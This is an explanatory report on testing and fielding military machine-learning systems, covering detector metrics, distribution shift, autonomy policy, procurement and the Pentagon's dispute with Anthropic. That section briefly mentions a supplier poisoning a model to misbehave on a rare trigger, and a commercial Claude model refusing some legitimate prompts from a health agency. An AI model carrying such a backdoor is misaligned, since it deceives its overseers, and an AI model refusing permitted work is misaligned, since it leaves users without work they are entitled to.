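# How armed forces test and field machine-learning systems, with Sweden as a detailed case

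## Learned systems in armed forces and the path into service

A learned system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles and drones in camera images, suggest plans to headquarters staff, steer aircraft and munitions, and draft text. The technique behind them is machine learning, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) defines, using the Alan Turing Institute's wording, as algorithms that find patterns in sample data and apply them to new data. These systems are difficult to test mostly because the new data may not resemble the sample.

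Wide adoption of AI is now official policy in the United States. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

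### Training a vehicle detector, and using it in snow

A developer who wants a small drone to detect vehicles on the ground might collect several thousand camera images in summer and have people draw a box around every vehicle. A training program then passes each image through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Over many rounds, the network learns to detect vehicles without anyone writing down what a vehicle looks like. The developer then freezes the weights, and the detector is ready for use.

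This is supervised learning, because people supplied the right answers. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre, 2022) distinguishes it from unsupervised learning, which looks for groupings in unlabelled data, and from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

To find out how good the detector is, the developer needs test data: labelled images that played no part in the training. A score on the training images would partly measure memorisation. The detector can go wrong by missing a vehicle that is there or by marking one that is not, and two figures keep these errors apart:

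- Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds.
- Precision is the share of its detections that are real vehicles.

A detector can have respectable precision but poor recall. In *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region*, Mokayed, Saini and colleagues (2024) ran common detectors on drone footage of snowy northern Sweden. After tuning, one reached 77.1% precision and 34.6% recall. At those rates, it would find 346 of 1,000 vehicles, miss 654 and add about 100 false detections. Most detectors give each possible detection a confidence score, and the developer sets the threshold above which it counts. Lowering the threshold finds more vehicles but usually raises more false alarms.

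The unit now uses its summer detector in winter. Cars under snow blend into the ground, the light is flat, and the images differ from everything in the training data. A difference like this between training or test data and the data met in use is called a distribution shift. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues measured its effect in *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), using simulated aerial pictures of a city in which the detector had to find vehicles, pedestrians and two other kinds of object. They trained a detector on 1,000 clear-weather images. On new clear-weather images, it had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.62. On three test sets with mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, precision fell to 0.35, 0.16 and 0.50, and recall to 0.27, 0.14 and 0.35. In the worst set, it found about one object in seven, and roughly five out of six detections were wrong. A detector trained mainly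 on snow did better on all three sets, but still scored well below its result on images like those it was trained on.

Distribution shift takes several forms, which can be defined in terms of an image *x* and its correct label *y*. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images *p(x)* changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained by day and used at night, and snow is another example. In a label shift, the mix of labels *p(y)* changes, for instance because a new type of vehicle appears or a rare one becomes common. In a concept shift, the images stay the same but *p(y|x)* changes. For example, a pickup truck that counted as civilian last month may now count as military because the enemy has begun to mount guns on that model. More pictures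 of snow help with the covariate shift that snow causes, but not with a concept shift.

The type of error that bad weather increases also matters. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) rendered the same simulated scenes in clear and bad weather and ran drone detectors on both. Heavy and light snow together raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points on average, while the share of false detections barely changed. An operator would have no warning of this failure, because a screen with a missed drone looks the same as a screen with no drone.

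Lenhard and colleagues also made real recordings at two urban sites in summer and winter, filming from fixed positions, and used a detector designed for cluttered backgrounds. The detector missed 31% of drones in summer and 21% in winter at one site, and about 8% and 3% at the other, probably because bare trees hide drones less well than trees in leaf. At the second site, however, the detector placed its boxes around drones less accurately in winter, and false detections were more common. Only a test at the place of use can therefore show how the season will affect a detector.

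The result of even a careful test depends on how the tester divides the footage. In *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored one detector on the Swedish footage under two schemes. In the older scheme, the frames for checking progress during training came from the same videos as the training frames, and the final test used two other videos. The detector scored 61.3 out of 100 on average precision, which combines precision and recall. In the second scheme, training, checking and testing used entirely separate videos, with a single video of fresh snow for the final test, and the score fell to 46.6. The test footage changed along with the scheme, so the drop has more than one cause, but a buyer who saw only the higher score would expect too much of the detector.

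Engineers call the range of conditions in which a detector must work its operational design domain. The military counterpart is a system's approved operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, targets, opponents and tasks for which it has been tested and approved. Opponents are included because they can deliberately cause a shift with camouflage, decoys or jamming.

### Four uses and what an error costs

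**Recognising objects in sensor data.** This group includes the vehicle detector, drone detectors and programs that sort sonar or radar signals. If a detector misses an attack drone, the drone may reach its target. A false alarm may waste an interceptor or lead to a strike that kills the people in a civilian car. An armed force would reasonably set different thresholds for the same detector at an air base under attack and on patrol in a populated town.

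**Recommending decisions.** A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. In May 2021, during the exercise Spring Storm, soldiers of the British 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, it cut planning time significantly with results of equal or higher quality, but its account gives no figures. A bad recommendation does harm only if someone accepts it, which gives some protection. However, a flawed plan can look sensible, and staff may spend little of the time they saved checking it.

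**Steering vehicles or weapons.** When a learned system steers, an error moves the vehicle or weapon within a fraction of a second. A vehicle may crash or stray over a border, and a munition may home in on the wrong object. There may be no time for a person to catch the error, so people have to do their checking earlier, when they design the system and decide where to use it.

**Producing text.** Language models generate text one fragment at a time from patterns in very large collections of writing. They can summarise reports, draft orders and write computer code. The Pentagon put procedures for AI-assisted software development into effect in September 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). A month later it launched a pilot that uses AI to classify and handle sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use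 AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). A system that marks a secret paragraph as releasable may cause a leak, and one that marks too much as secret keeps material from people who need it. An invented detail in an intelligence summary can pass into later documents that cite it. Errors in free text are also harder to count than missed vehicles, since a good summary can take many forms.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over directly

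Developers of safety-critical software have long relied on tracing. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they link each requirement to part of the design, then to lines of code, and then to tests. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to check that the code implements every requirement and contains nothing that no requirement calls for. If an autopilot must limit the bank angle, for example, the reviewer can find the lines of code that limit it.

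With the vehicle detector, this breaks down between the requirement and the implementation. The requirement may be to find 90% of vehicles in given conditions, but no particular weight corresponds to it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. It quotes an aviation report: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also attributes the problem to outputs that vary from one run to the next. That is true of language models that choose words partly at random, but a detector with frozen weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. The problem with the detector is that a slightly different image may produce a different answer, and the change cannot be traced to any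 line of code.

Aviation standards also call for finished documents at the end of each phase, whereas developers of learned systems repeatedly collect data, train models, find failures and collect more data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this mismatch and cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality.

Mathematical proof is an alternative in narrow cases. Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a small network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that proving such properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst cases, and puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Proof also requires an exactly stated property, which detectors often lack. An engineer can write a formula for a safe distance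 between two aircraft, but not one that defines "vehicle" in terms of pixels.

Older methods such as ordinary tracing still work for the software around the network, including the code that passes a detection to a weapon or stops the motor. Evidence about the learned part has to come mostly from measuring its behaviour on well-chosen data and in the field.

### The kinds of testing

Test and evaluation means measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. It includes verification, which checks that the system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. If the specification doesn't cover snow, the summer detector can pass verification but fail validation with a brigade in the north.

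In developmental testing, engineers measure a system's performance while they are still building it, look for causes of failure and repair them. They can vary one condition at a time, which makes a cause easier to isolate. In an operational test, ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions, with the usual fatigue, bad radio links and, ideally, someone playing an opponent. These tests reveal problems caused by conditions that nobody thought to vary during development.

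Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. The decision is based on test results but is separate from testing, and it applies only to what the requirements cover.

### Degrees of weapon autonomy

For weapons, it matters who chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but many discussions start from the terms in the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which the White House ordered the department to update in June 2026.

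A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, and guide itself on the final approach. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. An example would be a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it.

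Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its use as well as its technology. A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator's selection still applies.

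The UK Ministry of Defence uses a five-level scale, from human-operated to highly autonomous, that also covers unarmed systems. Neither scale shows whether a system uses machine learning. A weapon can select targets by simple hand-written rules, and a learned detector can be part of a weapon that fires only at targets a person has picked.

### From military need to withdrawal

A new system usually goes through the following steps, though some overlap and urgent programmes compress them.

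| Step | What happens | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A unit or headquarters describes a task it cannot do well enough | User |
| Requirements | The need becomes measurable statements, including the conditions of use | User and buyer |
| Development | Engineers collect data, train the system and repair failures | Developer |
| Developmental test | Engineers measure the system against the requirements | Developer and tester |
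| Operational test | Ordinary users try it in realistic conditions | Tester, with users |
| Legal review | Lawyers check whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully | Legal reviewer |
| Approval | An official accepts the remaining risk and sets the approved operating conditions | Approving authority |
| Service | Units use the system and report failures and changed conditions | User |
| Change | Engineers retrain or modify it, and testers decide which tests to repeat | Developer and tester |
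| Withdrawal | The authority ends the approval and units stop using the system | Approving authority |

A learned system may need changing often after it enters service, since new data can call for retraining, and retraining can alter behaviour that earlier tests had covered. The tester needs some independence from the developer, who has an interest in a good result, and from the buyer, who has a schedule to keep.

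Countries divide these roles differently. In the U.S. Department of Defense, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing of weapons with autonomy, a separate director oversees operational testing, and the military services carry out much of the work. According to the British defence ministry's 2022 strategy, AI in defence has no single overall owner; head office sets policy, and each part of the organisation pursues the forms of AI most relevant to it. In Sweden, the armed forces are the user, and a separate agency, the Defence Materiel Administration, does most of the buying.

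The path into service is also changing. In November 2026 Hegseth issued a corrected version of new guidance on counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says the guidance aims to reform approval processes that have historically been lengthy. Armed forces can shorten such a process by reducing the wait between offices or by testing less, but less testing leaves more errors for units to find in service.

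## Deciding whether to adopt a learned system

Units will find fewer errors in service if their force rejects systems that offer little or whose mistakes nobody can catch. Six questions help identify such systems before testing begins. Their order matters because a weak answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. The table applies the questions to two systems. A maintenance predictor takes sensor readings from a fleet of trucks and warns when a gearbox is likely to fail. A target recogniser marks enemy vehicles in drone footage so that a crew can attack them.

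| Question | Maintenance predictor | Target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| What task should improve? | Keeping trucks on the road | Finding enemy vehicles faster, or finding more of them |
| What does the present method achieve? | Workshop records show how many gearboxes fail between inspections | Often unknown until someone scores human observers on the same footage |
| Do representative data exist? | Largely, since the fleet produces them every day | Rarely, since the enemy owns the vehicles and can change how they look |
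| What does an error cost? | A wasted inspection or a stranded truck | A missed attacker, or an attack on the wrong people |
| Can a person catch it in time? | A mechanic has days and can open the gearbox | A crew may have seconds and see only the same image |
| Who controls the model and its updates? | Possibly the truck's manufacturer | Possibly a software company, though the force may need changes within days |

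A buyer cannot interpret a learned system's score without a figure for the method already in use. The detector that found about a third of the vehicles in Swedish snow would help a unit with hundreds of hours of footage and nobody to watch it, but a unit that used it to replace an observer who finds most of the vehicles would be worse off.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, advises that a test set should be large enough to give statistically relevant results and representative of the whole data set. A military buyer also needs the data set to match the conditions of use. Even the truck fleet's data may not, since the records come from peacetime driving, and in a war crews may overload their trucks and put off servicing.

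For the truck fleet, let *p* be the share of the predictor's warnings that are correct, *I* the workshop hours an inspection takes, and *B* the workshop hours taken up by the breakdown that a correct warning prevents. Acting on a warning saves time on average when *pB* > *I*, or *p* > *I*/*B*. If an inspection takes 3 hours and a roadside breakdown takes 30, the workshop should act on the warnings as long as more than one in ten is correct, so a predictor can be worth buying even if most of its warnings are wrong.

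The same calculation does not work for the target recogniser. There is no accepted way to weigh harm to the people in a civilian car against missed tanks, and the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, however well the system performs on average.

Users also learn more about the predictor's errors than about the recogniser's. A mechanic who opens the gearbox finds out whether the warning was correct, and a missed failure becomes clear when the truck breaks down, so the fleet builds up a record of errors through ordinary use. A crew using the recogniser may never find out what they hit or whether it overlooked a vehicle. The force can therefore reasonably start using the predictor early and improve it as it goes, but it needs most of its evidence about the recogniser before fielding it.

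A bad answer need not end the project. The force could instead use the same recogniser to pick out stretches of recorded footage for an intelligence analyst, who has time to compare them with other sources. The software and its error rates would be unchanged, but an error would do less harm and the analyst would have a fair chance of catching it.

### How countries sort uses of AI

A national list of permitted uses can settle only the easy cases, because the same software can suit one role and not another. In 2020 Finland divided military uses of AI into acceptable, grey and prohibited areas. A project leader could quickly classify a maintenance predictor under such a scheme. The target recogniser would be harder to classify because its risk depends on what the force connects it to, so someone would still have to work through the questions above.

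The British strategy of 2022 sorts technology by maturity. "AI Now" covers techniques that are ready for use, and "AI Next" covers research on later generations. This helps set spending priorities, but a mature technique can still do great harm in the wrong role. UK officials assess ethical risk by applying a set of principles case by case.

Norway has an AI strategy for its defence sector, and Estonia's dates from 2026. Both countries and the UK belong to NATO, whose members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. A buyer can use these principles as a checklist, but not to rank one application above another.

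In the United States, the White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies class an AI use as "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses. GAO notes that the defence department does not have to, although it keeps a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, includes an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to rank a large group of the department's AI projects by speed and impact.

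### The American turn towards speed

The strategy, a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, is meant to create an "AI-first" force. Its central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that a model does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth neither defined the term nor estimated either risk. The claim depends on the premise that military AI is a race that the faster side wins.

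Several of the orders bear directly on testing:

- Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models for use within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion in choosing them.
- Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must remove blockers, alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
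- The department's AI office must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission figures.

The strategy also names seven "pace-setting projects", with a first demonstration by users due within six months. One is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems, another to develop AI agents for battle management, and a third, GenAI.mil, to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

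There is a serious case for adopting learned systems quickly. Commercial models improve so fast that a force with a two-year approval process will always use obsolete ones, and an older model may be less reliable as well as less capable. Soldiers who try a system in the field find uses and faults that no one in an office would have predicted. Existing methods also produce errors, which continue while a force waits for a better one. If an opponent fields a working system first, people may die because of the delay.

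Rapid release works well when users notice failures and can report them, as they would with the gearbox, but badly when failures are rare, severe or invisible. High usage figures do not show that a system is reliable, since people may use it heavily because it is convenient and they have not noticed its mistakes. The 30-day target adds another difficulty, because the month has to cover repeated tests of the new model, security checks and installation. Hegseth's argument is therefore fairly convincing for maintenance and office work and much weaker for choosing targets, but the strategy applies the same general rule to both.

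In June, President Donald Trump extended the push to all national security agencies with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That fairly summarises the purpose, but Trump requires more assurance than Hegseth did. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is similar to alignment, which Hegseth was willing to accept in imperfect form.

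The definition of robustness is especially demanding because it requires a system to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can sample such circumstances but cannot list them all, and the definition sets no minimum level of performance. Much will depend on the standard methods for testing national security AI. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had to submit these methods for review within 120 days, by early October. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

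The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum's attention to testing, technical staff and autonomous weapons. However, Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, also recalls the group's earlier finding that the Pentagon had neglected hiring AI specialists in its rush to adopt. Hegseth's strategy does order hiring plans within 60 days, so the neglect may be more in practice than in policy. Hiring matters for testing in any case, because a department that wants a new model every few weeks needs people who can evaluate models at that pace. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy, a criticism that could still apply to a system that passed every technical test.

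### Buying from commercial suppliers

Armed forces that want the newest models mostly have to buy them from companies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites a Stanford estimate that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four at the defence department and the others at three civilian agencies, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. The sample is too small to represent all federal buying, but it shows where buyers can overlook questions about whether to adopt a system.

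Companies sometimes offered a capability before the agency had stated any requirement for AI. The buyer then looks for a task to suit the product, and may never measure how well its current method works. Some agencies bought AI as a product, such as software, and others as a service in which the vendor continually supplies the outputs. A force that owns a product can usually keep using the version it tested. With a service, the vendor may be able to replace the model without changing the interface, so the contract needs to require notice of any change and time to test the new model.

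None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it. An office that had learned which data rights or testing clauses to demand therefore had no regular way to tell the next office. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

A bad contract is harder to escape when a force depends on a single vendor. In his memorandum, Trump calls for models from several vendors and blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Hegseth's strategy requires modular designs, in which another company can replace a component without help from the main contractor. Both measures make switching easier, but two language models that fit the same interface can make quite different mistakes. A force that wants a real alternative therefore has to test the second model too, and keep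 testing it as both models change.

The White House memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. The wording clearly covers a remote off switch. It is less clear whether it covers a licence clause that forbids certain uses, and that question was already in court by June.

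### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic develops the Claude family of language models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the defence department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

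That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited training and test results to argue that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He objected to surveillance partly because existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

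Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two statutes.

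The technical justification came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In a four-page memorandum, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained this claim by describing a meeting at which, by his account, the company's leaders expected the department to call for permission before any exception to the two limits. Either concern would be a good reason for a commander to reject a system.

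The evidence did not support the first of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to a deployed model. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and the military usage policy was only a contractual limit. A deployed Claude model does not change. Updating it means replacing the whole model, and the department and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it for operations.

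The government then shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might deliberately "poison" a future version of Claude. Testing offers only partial protection against this, since a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only on a rare signal that no tester thinks to try. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

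In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. A model's training can therefore limit its use even when the contract does not and nobody has acted in bad faith. Before buying a model, a force should test it on the force's own legitimate but sensitive tasks.

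On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and misapplied the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She noted that, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Lin left the department free to choose another vendor. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

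The second statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security, led to the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted Hegseth's decision. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute doesn't require hostile intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a system could mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" could mean to decline to allow something. Judge Karen LeCraft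 Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

The government is right that a force should not discover a supplier's limits during an operation. The force can avoid this by agreeing with the supplier on permitted uses, refusals, updates and exit terms before units depend on the system, and by choosing another supplier if this one won't agree. Punishing a supplier for stating its limits can make testing harder, because developers often know best where their models fail and may be slower to say so if a warning about reliability can count against them.

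The two rulings concern different statutes, so neither cancels the other. The second designation remains in place and keeps Anthropic out of the military procurements it covers. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take up this one as well.

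## Setting limits on autonomy and checking that a weapon is lawful

After a force settles on a useful system and a reliable supplier, the system may still have to pass two more checks before fielding if it is a weapon. First, senior officials decide whether the weapon may select and engage targets with as little human involvement as its designers intend. Their decision depends on national policy, which a government can change. The second check is the legal weapons review, in which lawyers determine whether the force can use the weapon lawfully.

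A weapon can meet the limits on autonomy and fail the legal review, or the reverse. A laser built to blind enemy soldiers needs no approval for autonomy if a soldier aims it by hand, but a 1995 treaty bans it. Lawyers might accept an autonomous gun for use on an empty stretch of sea, but officials might still reject it because an enemy could hijack its software.

### Which weapons need senior approval in the United States

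The United States issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. A former Pentagon official whose office later rewrote the directive says in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that it was the first such policy in the world. The current text dates from 25 January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not seem to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The department could have issued a revision without publicity, but it cleared the 2023 text for public release.

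The U.S. Department of Defense applies the directive to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In most programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build and try out early versions without this approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even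 as a prototype, so a unit can't take an unapproved weapon into combat by calling it an experiment.

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
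- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Autonomous weapons can be exempt from senior approval only if they target objects, not people. A gun that guards a base by selecting and shooting at intruders needs that approval even if a soldier supervises it. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review and get the ordinary purchasing approvals, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

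In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the list of things that officials verify, but not the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive. However, it removes the senior officials' check on how well those duties were carried out.

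Little public information exists about the review. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson said in 2019, when the requirement was seven years old, that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Developers may have stayed within the exemptions, or they may have avoided autonomy because they expected the review to be burdensome.

### What the officials must verify

The officials see mostly designs and plans before development, and test results before fielding.

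| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and tactics allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item, though the general policy still applies |
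| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
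| Operators | No separate item | They can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For weapons that use AI, officials also check consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI at both stages.

None of these items has a pass mark. Testing must be as thorough as the potential consequences of an unintended engagement warrant, so officials must decide how many errors to accept. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which allows officials to approve a weapon that they know will sometimes hit the wrong target. The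 directive adds that minimising failure does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive bans no type of weapon, as the legal publication Lawfare points out, and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. An article in War on the Rocks describes two opposite misreadings of it. Advocacy groups thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon thought the directive banned them.

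The rule also does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 version, and it does not appear in the 2023 version either. Before development, the officials look for human judgment in planning how a weapon will be used as well as in using it. A commander could satisfy the rule by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, then launching a weapon that finds its own targets within those limits.

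The surrounding provisions make the rule more specific. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the commander's limits must break off or ask for more input. Operators need controls they can understand and training in what the weapon can't do. Commanders can hardly judge whether to send a weapon into a town if they don't know how it behaves in towns, so the rule depends on test results reaching the people who use the weapon.

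But the directive does not define "appropriate". Two officials could review the same weapon and evidence, disagree about whether it leaves enough to human judgment, and both cite the directive correctly. This lets the department treat a missile-defence gun differently from a weapon that hunts vehicles, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that the department has broken its own rule.

### The legal weapons review

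Most states have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Because the article covers methods, a new way of using an old weapon can also require a review. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews whenever the military intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

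Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. It does not specify who should review a weapon or what standard of evidence to apply, and it does not require anyone to publish the result, so outsiders rarely learn how a state assessed a particular weapon.

A reviewer first checks whether the weapon itself breaks any rules, such as the bans on chemical weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Machine learning seldom affects the results of these checks, which depend mostly on the warhead, but it matters much more for the rules about attacks.

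The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is unlawful however it is used. The reviewer of a weapon that uses machine learning needs to know how often it attacks something other than its intended target and what it tends to mistake for that target. An average error rate is not enough, because two recognisers with the same rate pose different risks to civilians if one mistakes rocks for tanks and the other mistakes buses for tanks.

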